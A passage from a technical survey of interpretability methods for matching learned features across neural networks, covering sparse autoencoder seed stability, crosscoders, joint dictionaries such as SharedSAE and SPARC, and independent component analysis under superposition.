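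This is good evidence that the stable matches are genuine, but it doesn't refute the subspace explanation for unstable latents, which by definition had no close match to test. Lim and colleagues also trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, as in the other two studies of SAE seeds that report their data order. They suspect this makes the SAEs easier to match, so overlap could be lower when the order changes too.

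### Early comparisons between language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, made one of the first comparisons of SAE latents across full-sized language models. The only earlier quantitative study they knew of used two models with one layer each. They compared models that share a tokenizer, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, as follows:

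1. Run both models on the same 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and pair each latent with the most correlated latent in the other model.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose strongest tokens have nothing in common.
3. Keep only one-to-one pairs.
4. Compare the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using SVCCA, which reduces each set to its leading directions and averages the canonical correlations between them.
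5. Repeat the comparison with the pairs shuffled.

The SVCCA score therefore measures whether latents that fire together also have a similar geometry in the two models. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. Some groups of related latents also had high scores. Latents for emotion words in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled, although there were only 24 pairs. But latents for countries in two 2B Gemma models scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

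These results show that some latents correspond across models, but not what proportion do. In the comparison of the two Gemma 2 models, only about 20% of pairs passed the filters, which favored pairs that already looked alike.

Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model, Pythia-70M. SAEs for the same layer scored only 0.376 on average. These SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, while the public SAEs used for the main Pythia comparison were trained on about 8 billion. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two SAE seeds scored 0.94. Neither score is a suitable baseline for the 0.70 between the Gemma models, whose SAEs differed in type and training.

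### Pythia and Mamba

In a better-controlled study, *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state. Both models use the same tokenizer and training data. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model. For each Pythia latent, they then computed correlations over a million tokens with the latents in every Mamba layer and took the highest.

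They ran the same search against a Pythia model trained with a different seed and against new SAEs trained on the original Pythia. The table shows the average best correlation for each comparison.

| Setup | Same Pythia, new SAEs | Another Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAEs | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

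For the first row, Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia's latents to random SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The average best correlation was almost always below 0.196, so the matches with Mamba are far better than chance. Neurons matched much less well than the latents did, at 0.291.

Changing the architecture made little difference for most individual latents. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the correlation with the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the correlation with the best match in the other Pythia. Latents also tended to match at similar relative depths, so layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually corresponded to a layer near 10 of Mamba's 24.

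### The same-network reference

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two models seems to come from the SAEs. The correlation between the models was 0.681, but new SAEs on the same Pythia reached only 0.806, as the first column of that table shows. So about 61% of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score of 1 was already there when the network hadn't changed. With TopK SAEs, it was 77%. These percentages are rough, because losses in correlation don't simply add up.

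Suppose two networks contain exactly the same features, and each SAE has an independent 60% chance of finding any one of them. A latent from the first network's SAE will then have a counterpart in the second's only 60% of the time. Two SAEs trained on the same network would also agree 60% of the time, so the missing matches come from the SAEs, not from differences between the networks. If the networks shared only half of their features, about 30% of latents would have a counterpart.

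Dividing the cross-network score by the same-network score gives 0.3/0.6, or 50%, the correct answer here. In practice, the ratio could be too high, because SAEs may find shared features more reliably than features that only one network has. This correction applies to the share of matched latents, not directly to average correlations.

The reference needs to come from SAEs of the same type and size, with the same amount of training and the same test inputs. Wang and colleagues' reference ranged from 0.726 to 0.878 across the three setups. The 0.792 between the large Pythia and Mamba models is higher than the 0.726 between two sets of TopK SAEs on the small Pythia, but this doesn't mean that features match better across architectures than within one network. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error in any SAE study, and reporting this stability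 is essential when comparing networks.

### Many-to-one matches and common tokens

Many-to-one matching can also raise the average similarity, and never lowers it, because a latent's best match is always at least as good as its one-to-one partner. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for French text, and another divides the same text equally among five latents. If French is rare and the latents fire with constant strength, each of the five correlates at about 0.45 with the single latent. The average over the five is then 0.45 with many-to-one matching, but only 0.09 with one-to-one matching if the other four have to take unrelated partners.

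Many-to-one scores also depend on the direction of the search. Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba but 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia, which is higher than the 0.725 between the two Pythia models. They attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple latents from early layers, which match more easily.

Many of the simplest latents respond to a single token, such as a comma. These often had correlations close to 1 across models, while latents for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. One Pythia latent responded to particular kinds of written work. Its best match in Mamba, with a correlation of only 0.355, responded to words about books, videos and events. As with the word detectors in Case 5, high correlations for single-token latents are weak evidence that two networks process text in similar ways. One remedy would be to subtract each latent's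 average activation for the current token before calculating correlations, leaving only its response to context.

These effects apply to average correlations, but other scores can behave differently. When Lan and colleagues removed many-to-one pairs and common tokens, their SVCCA scores mostly went up. For one pair of Pythia layers, keeping only one-to-one pairs raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. SVCCA compares the geometry of the decoder directions, and pairing several different directions with the same partner distorts it.

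### Repeated runs for ICA

ICA needs the same check. When Li, Matsuda and Yanaka ran ICA ten times on word embeddings (Case 3), most components did not recur reliably, even within one language. Correcting only the SAE scores for instability would make a comparison of ICA with SAEs across networks unfair. With only one ICA fit per network, attributing every mismatch to differences between the networks would also be misleading.

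Refitting ICA to the same activations from a new random start tests only whether the algorithm reaches the same solution. Using different text as well tests whether the sample was large enough. The mean correlation coefficient suits both tests if the two fits use the same network and coordinates. Subspace overlap would be uninformative for a full-width fit, because 768 components in a 768-dimensional layer always span the whole space, even if the individual directions are unstable.

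Sources from a single AVICA fit don't need to be matched between networks. However, AVICA's likelihood can have several local maxima, so a second fit could return different shared sources that are also perfectly aligned across the networks. Researchers would have to match sources from repeated fits before treating any of them as a reproducible feature.

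## Case 7: one dictionary trained on several networks or layers

A joint dictionary is one set of latents that reconstructs the activations of several networks. Latent 500, for example, is the same latent in all of them, so the latents don't need to be matched afterwards. In this respect, joint dictionaries are the closest SAE equivalent of AVICA. But training pushes the networks toward shared latents, which makes it harder to tell how much they had in common to begin with.

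### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. If xⁱ is network i's activation vector on an input, a crosscoder works as follows:

- Encoder: f = ReLU(Σᵢ Eⁱxⁱ + b)
- Decoder: x̂ⁱ = Dⁱf + cⁱ
- Loss: Σᵢ ‖xⁱ − x̂ⁱ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ Σᵢ ‖dⱼⁱ‖

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every network contributes to the same vector f of latent activations, but each has its own decoder Dⁱ, whose column dⱼⁱ is latent j's direction in that network. The last term encourages sparsity by penalizing each active latent for the length of its direction in every network. If a latent helps to reconstruct only one network's activations, training can shrink its directions in the other networks towards zero, which avoids most of the penalty. Comparing the lengths of a latent's directions therefore gives a rough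 indication of whether it is shared or private.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so we can infer little from this about separately trained networks.

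In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three models tended to share latents, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. They describe all these results as preliminary.

### Universal SAEs and SPARC

A crosscoder needs activations from every network to calculate f. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. At each training step, their method (USAE) picks one network at random, encodes its activations with its own encoder, and uses the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of all the networks. Each encoder therefore learns to work without the others.

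A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) with 6,144 latents was trained on three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT). Over a thousand latents fired about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same image patches. When a latent fired in one model, it fired in all three only 27% to 34% of the time on average, depending on the model. Some latents fired only in DinoV2, including several for converging perspective lines.

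Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the USAE with an SAE trained on each model alone. Between 23% and 38% of the USAE's latents had a counterpart in the single-model SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that joint training may find concepts that separate training misses. But two SAEs trained on the same network also differ in many of their latents (Case 6), and the comparison's only baseline was random directions. Training a second SAE on each model would show how much of the mismatch is ordinary instability.

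Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) designed *SPARC* so that all the networks activate the same latents. It gives each network its own encoder, adds up the encoders' outputs and selects the k latents with the largest totals. Every network must use these k latents, but each keeps its own activation values for them. The loss measures how well each network's latents reconstruct its own activations, and a second term, called cross-reconstruction, measures how well they reconstruct the other networks' activations.

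### Agreement created by joint selection

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC on three sets of activations: DINO's for images, CLIP's for the same images, and CLIP's for their captions. For each latent, they collected the labels of the 50 test images that activated it most strongly in each set, then scored the overlap between the labels from 0 to 1.

| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
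|---|---|---|
| All networks select together | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Each network selects alone | 0.26 | 0.17 |

USAE scored 0.22. Most of SPARC's advantage comes from joint selection, which also makes the test easier. A latent can fire on an image only if it is selected for every network. If it fires on exactly 50 images, those are its top 50 in every network, so the overlap is perfect even if its activation strengths on those images differ completely between networks.

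Correlations have the same problem. Suppose joint selection picks a latent on 1% of inputs, and on those inputs its activations in two networks are unrelated, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Both activations are zero on all other inputs, so their correlation over all inputs is 0.80. A fairer test selects each network's latents using only that network's activations, then compares the results on new inputs.

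Averaging creates a similar problem for ICA. AVICA estimates a source from the weighted average of the networks' readings, so each reading is part of the estimate. If m networks have unrelated readings of equal variance, each reading still correlates at 1/√m with their plain average, which is 0.71 for two networks and 0.32 for ten. Noise weights can make this worse. With the weights from the earlier three-view example (0.615, 0.308 and 0.077), view 1 would correlate at 0.89 with the weighted average of three unrelated readings. To test whether a network contains a source, researchers should estimate the source from the other networks and compare it with the left-out network's own reading on new inputs.

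### How SharedSAE works

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) designed *SharedSAE* so that each model could use the joint dictionary alone. They trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, four language models from different developers. Their tokenizers differ, so the rows of the models' activation tables don't line up.

One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so the aligner matches windows of text instead of individual tokens. For each of the four models, it starts a window with the next token. If the windows don't all contain the same text, it repeatedly adds a token to whichever window has the shortest text until they match. It then records each model's activations at the last token of its window.

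About 93% of windows needed only one token from each model. All but nine of the 11,504 chunks of text aligned completely, and the failures involved long strings of digits and scripts such as Khmer. AVICA could use the same procedure to compare models with different tokenizers.

SharedSAE has 32,768 latents, of which 128 can be active at a time. As in SPARC, the models normally select latents together. The typical length of their activation vectors differs by a factor of about a thousand, so one model dominates a simple sum of their votes. In a preliminary test, Gemma supplied 93% of the total vote. SharedSAE therefore scales each model's vector of votes to length one before adding them, which gave each model about a quarter of the total. The scaling affects which latents are selected but not their activations.

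Half the time during training, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all the models, so that each model can later be used without the others. In the preliminary tests, when Gemma alone selected the latents, they explained 72.7% of its variance after training with this step, but only 15.5% after training without it.

The loss combines self-reconstruction with cross-reconstruction, as in SPARC, but rescales one model's latent activations before using them to reconstruct another model's activations. Removing cross-reconstruction hardly affected self-reconstruction, but it reduced the variance explained across models from 60.2% to 4.2%. A joint dictionary can therefore reconstruct every network's activations well even when the same latent represents different things in different networks.

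### Results on four language models

The table shows how well each method reconstructed activations on new text. "Prediction recovered" measures how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 1 if the predictions are as good as before and 0 if they are no better than with a constant vector.

| Method | Variance explained, mean | Variance explained, Gemma | Prediction recovered, mean |
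|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, each model alone | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, each model alone | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.882 |

Used alone, SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs. The crosscoder's low average is partly due to Gemma, but the crosscoder also came last on the other three models, averaging 0.687 compared with SharedSAE's 0.798. SPARC discards the length of each activation vector, so Ognev and colleagues supplied the true length when scoring it. With a fixed length for each model instead, SPARC's average fell to 0.490.

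Agreement was measured by correlating each latent's activations, including zeros, between every pair of models, then taking the median over pairs and the median of those values over latents.

| Method | Models select together | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | – | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 |

SPARC looks best when the models select latents together, and its median correlation is zero when they select separately. The zero exaggerates the disagreement because it comes from many rare latents that the other three models used but Gemma didn't. When selecting alone, Gemma used only 7,719 of SPARC's latents, whereas OLMo used 31,097. On the latents that Gemma shared with the other models, the median correlations were between 0.74 and 0.77.

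SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is 1.8 times the 0.428 from post-hoc matching, even though the matching allowed several latents to share a partner. It is also slightly higher than the 0.770 that Ognev and colleagues found between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds. On an average token, all four models independently selected 59 of the same 128 latents, compared with about 3 by chance. Only 1% to 2% of latents were detectors for a single token, so the agreement doesn't come mainly from recognizing the current word.

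Selecting latents separately for each model removes the artificial agreement that joint selection creates, but not the effect of training. SharedSAE's encoders learned to produce latents that could reconstruct the other models' activations, much as CCA finds directions that correlate across networks. Their agreement on new text is good evidence that all four models contain the same information in a linearly readable form, but it doesn't show that an SAE trained on one model alone would learn the same latents.

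The cross-reconstruction scores need more caution. Ognev and colleagues report that one model's latents reconstruct another's activations better than the best direct linear map (0.726 versus 0.610 on average, in a shorter training run). But the standard version of this test uses the target model to help select the latents, and uses the target's own activations for rescaling. A cleaner test used only the source model to select latents and kept the scale fixed. Its reconstructions recovered 94% of the target's prediction quality on average, compared with 95% to 97% for reconstructions from the target's own latents.

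Ognev and colleagues also trained three dictionaries with different SAE seeds, and the variance explained differed by at most 0.003 between them for any model. But dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can contain different latents, as in Case 6.

### Transferring labels and adding new models

A shared dictionary would save a lot of work if researchers could label each latent once and use the label for every model. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 latents with automatically written descriptions. Only about 17% of the latents had a description that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models. For these latents, the average clarity over all models was 0.85. Most descriptions for the separate SAEs also failed to reach 0.9, so the low pass rate is probably due more to the automatic labels than to sharing.

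A different test gave a stronger result. Each of 90 latents received four labels, one per model, each based on that model's strongest examples and written without seeing the other labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. However, most of the 90 came from a pool of latents chosen partly because their activations correlated well across models, so the result doesn't describe the whole dictionary.

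A latent with the same meaning in several models may still affect them differently. Ognev and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activations of all four models and listed the 30 tokens that it promoted most in each. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This probably underestimates how similar the effects are, because a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Scores for how well a latent's description predicted its causal effects had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 between models.

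To add a new model, the researchers freeze the dictionary and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets, using latents chosen by the original models. They tested this by training the dictionary on three models and adding the fourth. When the added model's encoder selected latents without the other models, it explained about 98% as much variance as that model's own SAE, averaged over the four choices of added model. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its standard attention layers with a different mechanism. Its variance explained was 0.779 when training had included selecting latents without the other models, and 0.349 when it had not.

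Much of the agreement seems to depend on the linear shared space described in Case 2. When Ognev and colleagues left out Gemma, they mapped its activations linearly to Qwen3's and applied Qwen3's encoder, which gave a correlation of 0.722 with the other models' latents. The trained encoder gave 0.785. The difference in reconstruction was much larger. The linear map reached 69% of the variance explained by the separate SAE, while the trained encoder and decoder reached 98%.

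### Private latents

A joint loss favors latents that reduce the error in several networks at once, so the dictionary can miss features that only one network has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) address this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving some latents for each of two models. Each model's decoder can use only that model's private latents and the shared ones. In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them private, all the crosscoders learned private concepts later than shared ones. The version with reserved latents recovered more of the private concepts, but it usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as private.

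They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of latents as private. The new crosscoder and a standard one both explained 81.7% of the variance. One of Qwen's private latents controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one of Llama's controlled claims of American superiority. Across three SAE seeds, the Qwen latent appeared every time and the Llama latent twice. Most private latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior.

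Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that a private latent in Qwen has no direct linear equivalent in Llama, so Llama may still have the concept. They choose the number of private latents in advance, so that number doesn't estimate how much the models differ. ShIndICA, by contrast, uses the error on new rows to choose how many sources are shared.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also separates shared from private latents. One term in its loss is lower when the models activate the same shared latents with similar strengths, and another prevents the private latents from dominating the reconstruction. Since agreement is part of the objective, a high agreement score during training mainly shows that the optimization worked.

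### Rotation before training, and separate training

In Case 2, an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia failed on another copy until McCann rotated the activations. *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) warns that comparing decoders can hide this failure, because the average best cosine similarity between the copies' decoder directions was still 0.91 to 0.93.

Váradi and Kmetty (2026) combine a rotation of this kind, called a Procrustes alignment, with a joint SAE for copies of BERT trained from different seeds. Rotating the activations first lets all the copies share one encoder and decoder. Separate encoders and decoders for each copy, as in SharedSAE, can absorb any rotation, so the alignment could make training easier but wouldn't change what the dictionary can represent.

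It is still unclear whether joint training finds better features than separate training. In a simulation by Ognev and colleagues, with 512 known concepts and three artificial models, a shared dictionary recovered the concepts better than separate SAEs did. The narrowest model benefited most, much as a noisy view does in AVICA.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports the opposite for image and text embeddings. It trains a separate SAE for each and reorders the text latents to match the image latents. This method recovered features more accurately and aligned them better than two methods that add an alignment term to the training loss. It also beat SAEs shared between images and text at finding the text that matches an image, and the reverse. Reordering leaves each SAE's directions unchanged, whereas an alignment term can distort them to increase agreement.

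### Recurrence across layers

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several layers of a single network. The simplest version, a multi-layer SAE, uses the same encoder and decoder for every layer and treats each layer's activation vector as a separate training example. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues credit Yun and colleagues with an early dictionary of this kind. A crosscoder instead gives each latent one activation per token and a separate direction in each layer, so one latent can represent a feature whose direction changes between layers.

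Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a language model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it didn't need a new copy of a feature for every layer. But with large amounts of compute, it needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most of the crosscoder's latents were strongest in one layer and weaker in the layers around it. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance but often drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent remained strong. Matching latents across distant layers by cosine similarity would therefore miss some matches that a crosscoder can find.

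A crosscoder over many layers is large. With 32,768 latents on the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, it would have about 604 million encoder and decoder weights, almost five times as many as GPT-2 small has. Lindsey and colleagues tried to save computation by masking, which restricts each latent to a window of neighboring layers, but no window size gave a clearly better trade-off. *fmxcoders* (2026) proposes crosscoders that are both masked and factorized. Factorization builds a large array of weights from smaller arrays, which leaves fewer numbers to learn.

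AVICA could treat layers as views too, but its assumption of independent noise would be hard to defend. The residual stream carries each layer's activations into the next, so if one layer deviates from a shared source, the next will probably deviate similarly.

### Comparison with AVICA

| | AVICA | Crosscoder | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | One value per source, estimated from all networks | One value per latent, calculated from all networks | The same latents for all networks, with separate activations |
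| Maps for each network | One invertible matrix | An encoder and a decoder | An encoder and a decoder |
| Disagreement | Gaussian noise with its own variance for each network and source | Part of the reconstruction error | Different activations, plus reconstruction error |
| Number of features | At most the width of the narrowest network | Can exceed the width | Can exceed the width |
| One network alone | Gives a noisy reading of each source | Not part of the design | Part of training |

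AVICA could find at most 1,152 sources in these four models, because Gemma-3-1B's residual stream has 1,152 dimensions and the other three models' have 2,048. SharedSAE has 32,768 latents. AVICA would have about 5.3 million parameters in its unmixing matrices, compared with SharedSAE's 478 million parameters.

AVICA's maps are invertible, so the same matrix determines how a source is read from a network's activations and how it is written to them. Joint SAEs learn these two maps separately, which lets an encoder suppress interference from overlapping features. AVICA can estimate the sources from one network using only the unmixing and shrinkage steps described earlier, without extra training, but the estimates may be poor if that network is noisy.

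None of the standard joint SAEs learns an explicit noise variance for each network and feature. A crosscoder can learn something like noise weights because it sums the encoders' outputs. If one network represents a feature unreliably, training can reduce that network's encoder weights for the corresponding latent. But those weights also depend on the scale of the network's activations and on overlap with other latents, so they can't be treated as noise estimates.

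SharedSAE has less freedom to weight models by their reliability. It gives every model the same total vote. It also fixes the length of each decoder direction at one, so a latent's activation must be large enough to reconstruct the model's own activations, and reducing a model's vote for one unreliable latent would worsen that reconstruction. Researchers could estimate noise variances afterwards from how much the models disagree when each selects latents alone, but the Gaussian model would fit poorly because most latents are zero on most tokens.

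## Where linearly mixed independent sources fail to describe activations

AVICA assumes that each network has as many dimensions as there are sources, that the sources are independent and mix linearly, and that each network adds independent Gaussian noise to them. Real activations probably violate all these assumptions to some extent. SAEs don't limit the number of sources to the number of dimensions, but they share several of the other problems.

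### More sources than dimensions

Superposition breaks the limit of one source per dimension. Suppose two networks of two neurons each carry three independent sources with variance one:

- Network C: neuron 1 = s₁ + s₃, neuron 2 = s₂ + s₃
- Network D: neuron 1 = s₁ − s₃, neuron 2 = s₂ − s₃

No linear map can recover the sources from network C alone. Its activations are (1, 1) both when s₁ = s₂ = 1 and s₃ = 0, and when s₁ = s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1. The best linear estimate of each source explains two thirds of its variance. For any number of uncorrelated sources, these shares add up to at most the number of dimensions. If GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions carried 32,768 such features, the average share would be at most 2.3%. ICA might still recover 700 of them perfectly, but the average for the rest would then be at most 0.2%. ICA can therefore find many interpretable components in a layer and still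 miss most of its features.

Placing C and D side by side gives four equations for three unknowns. Writing c₁, c₂, d₁ and d₂ for the four neurons,

s₁ = (c₁ + d₁)/2, s₂ = (c₂ + d₂)/2, s₃ = (c₁ − d₁)/2

The fourth equation is redundant because c₁ − c₂ always equals d₁ − d₂. ConcatICA could find all three sources by reducing the four columns to three and running ordinary ICA.

AVICA can fit only two sources here, because its likelihood requires a reading of every source from every network, and a 2 × 3 mixing matrix has no inverse or determinant. One source would probably be close to s₁ − s₂, the only combination on which the two networks agree exactly. The best remaining pair of readings has a correlation of only 1/3, so AVICA would estimate high noise for the second source. It would never return s₁ and s₂ separately. Rectangular mixing matrices would allow a third source, but the likelihood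 would no longer split into one-dimensional integrals.

Private features limit the benefit of stacking. With m networks of d dimensions, n shared features and p private features per network, linear recovery of the shared features requires n ≤ m(d − p). Recovering 32,768 shared features from networks of 768 dimensions therefore requires at least 43 networks if there are no private features, and at least 86 if each network has 384 private features. If each network's private features span all 768 dimensions, no number of networks is enough.

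Noise also limits how well stacking can recover the sources, especially when the networks are similar. If every neuron has independent noise of variance v, the best unbiased linear estimate of s₃ from C and D has an error variance of v/4. If D's neurons were instead s₁ + 0.9s₃ and s₂ + 0.9s₃, the error variance would be 100v. If a linear map turns one network's activations exactly into the other's, as with toy networks A and B, stacking adds no new equations. The good linear fits in Case 2 therefore suggest that stacking separately trained copies of a network would often gain little.

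### The same features in different arrangements

Superposition can also hide features that two networks share. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks that contain the same n uncorrelated features but pack them into d dimensions along independent random directions. The expected linear CKA is then about d/(d + n), or 0.023 for 768 dimensions and 32,768 features. In their simulations, two networks with only some features in common could have a higher CKA than two with identical features, if the second pair packed its features more tightly.

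The unrelated language models in Case 4 had CKA scores between 0.37 and 0.91, far above this prediction. This may be because real networks arrange their features in similar ways, but small samples and a few dominant directions can also raise CKA.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show that networks differing only in their seed can arrange features differently across their neurons. They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, then compared how each neuron combined the shared features. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Replacing the neurons with SAE latents raised the matching score considerably for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8. They suspect that the two 8-neuron networks had too few features in common.

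SAEs can handle superposition because they also use sparsity. In network C, the directions of the three sources are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one source is active at a time, the direction of the activations identifies it. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a general condition of this kind. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. If at most k features are active at once and the spark exceeds 2k, the activations determine the features uniquely. C's matrix has a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers one active source but not two.

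Liu, Issa and colleagues use k ln(n/k) as a rough minimum for the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n when the feature directions are random. With 64 active features out of 32,768, that is about 400, well below GPT-2 small's 768. But recovery also requires knowing the feature directions, which an SAE has to learn. In their simulations, SAEs trained without access to the true features recovered only part of the alignment that superposition had hidden.

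### Features that occur together

AVICA and ordinary ICA both assume independent sources, but features often form hierarchies. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and half of those are legal documents. A feature that is on for French and one that is on for French legal text would have a correlation of 0.69. FastICA can't return both, because its components must be uncorrelated. It could more easily return "French legal text" and "other French text", whose correlation is only −0.05. AVICA also favors this split because it assumes independence. If all the networks learned the same hierarchy, the split would be the same in each, so comparing them wouldn't expose the problem.

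SAEs can have a similar problem, called absorption. Once a latent for French legal text includes the direction for French, the general French latent can stay off on legal documents, so the SAE uses one fewer active latent. Barez and colleagues list absorption among the failure modes of SAEs. For ICA, the average of sᵢ²sⱼ² from Case 3 can reveal dependent components, which researchers could then interpret as a group.

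### Does ICA succeed through independence or sparsity?

If features are dependent, it may seem surprising that ICA finds interpretable components. Brain researchers have debated a similar question. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues tested FastICA and Infomax, then the two most widely used ICA algorithms for fMRI, in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009). They simulated two sources on a grid of 10,000 voxels, and each source had a rectangle of higher activity. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid and overlapped on 3%, which made the sources independent because 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.

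With one choice of activity levels, both algorithms failed to separate these independent sources. Both succeeded when the researchers moved one rectangle so that the two no longer overlapped, which made the sources dependent. With small rectangles covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded regardless of the overlap.

Daubechies and colleagues then showed flashing wedges to three people, varying how much the wedges overlapped. Overlap had little effect on the results, but both algorithms usually did better when the analysis covered more of the brain, so that a smaller share of the voxels was active. They concluded that the algorithms rely on sparsity more than on independence.

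*Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues, 2013) traced the failures to the distribution of the sources. FastICA and Infomax, as used in that study, assume that each source's distribution has a single peak and heavy tails. The sources with medium-sized rectangles had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. Calhoun and colleagues drew new independent sources with the same distributions and also tested ICA-EBM, which adapts to the shape of each source's distribution. In the table, an error of zero means perfect separation, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as good.

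| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

FastICA and Infomax did best with the very large active areas, which are the least sparse by the 2009 definition. This is good evidence that the shape of the distribution matters, but it doesn't rule out a role for sparsity. When almost every voxel is active, centering the data turns the few inactive ones into rare, large deviations, much like the active voxels of a sparse source. The new sources were also independent by design, so this experiment couldn't show whether the algorithms need independence.

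Both results make sense if FastICA and Infomax select mainly for heavy tails, which sparse sources have whether or not they are independent. AVICA also assumes heavy tails, so it may find sparse features that often occur together, and finding them would not be evidence that they are independent. More common features could be harder to find, because a feature that is simply on or off has negative excess kurtosis, meaning lighter tails than a Gaussian's, when it is on for between 21% and 79% of inputs. A natural remedy would be to have AVICA learn the source distributions, as ICA-EBM does.

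### Curved features

ICA and SAEs both represent a feature as a direction, but some features may need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle, and all seven are equally common. The excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every axis in the circle's plane, so it can't be used to choose two axes. The coordinates along any two perpendicular axes are uncorrelated but dependent, because when one is large in magnitude, the other must be small.

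AVICA could still align this plane across networks, but neither of the two sources it returned would be meaningful on its own. The average of s₁²s₂² would help detect the circle, since it would be 0.5 instead of the 1 expected from independent sources. An SAE might use one latent per day or a different set of directions around the circle, and the choice could depend on its seed.

Delisle and Tan cite earlier arguments that some structure in language models is hard to capture with a sparse linear decomposition, including *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear* by Engels and colleagues (2025). In Delisle and Tan's own tests, SAEs with 64 active latents failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component. Curved features could be one reason, but so could the small dictionaries and the limit of 64 active latents.

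### When two networks are linearly related

AVICA also needs the networks to encode a source linearly in the same way. For the layer just before the output, theory gives some reason to expect this. A language model's probability for token y after text x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation vector and g(y) is the token's output vector. Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same dimension, gives exactly the same probabilities. Comparing each token with a reference token y₀ gives

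f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Now choose d tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Let these differences be the columns of a matrix L, and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x)

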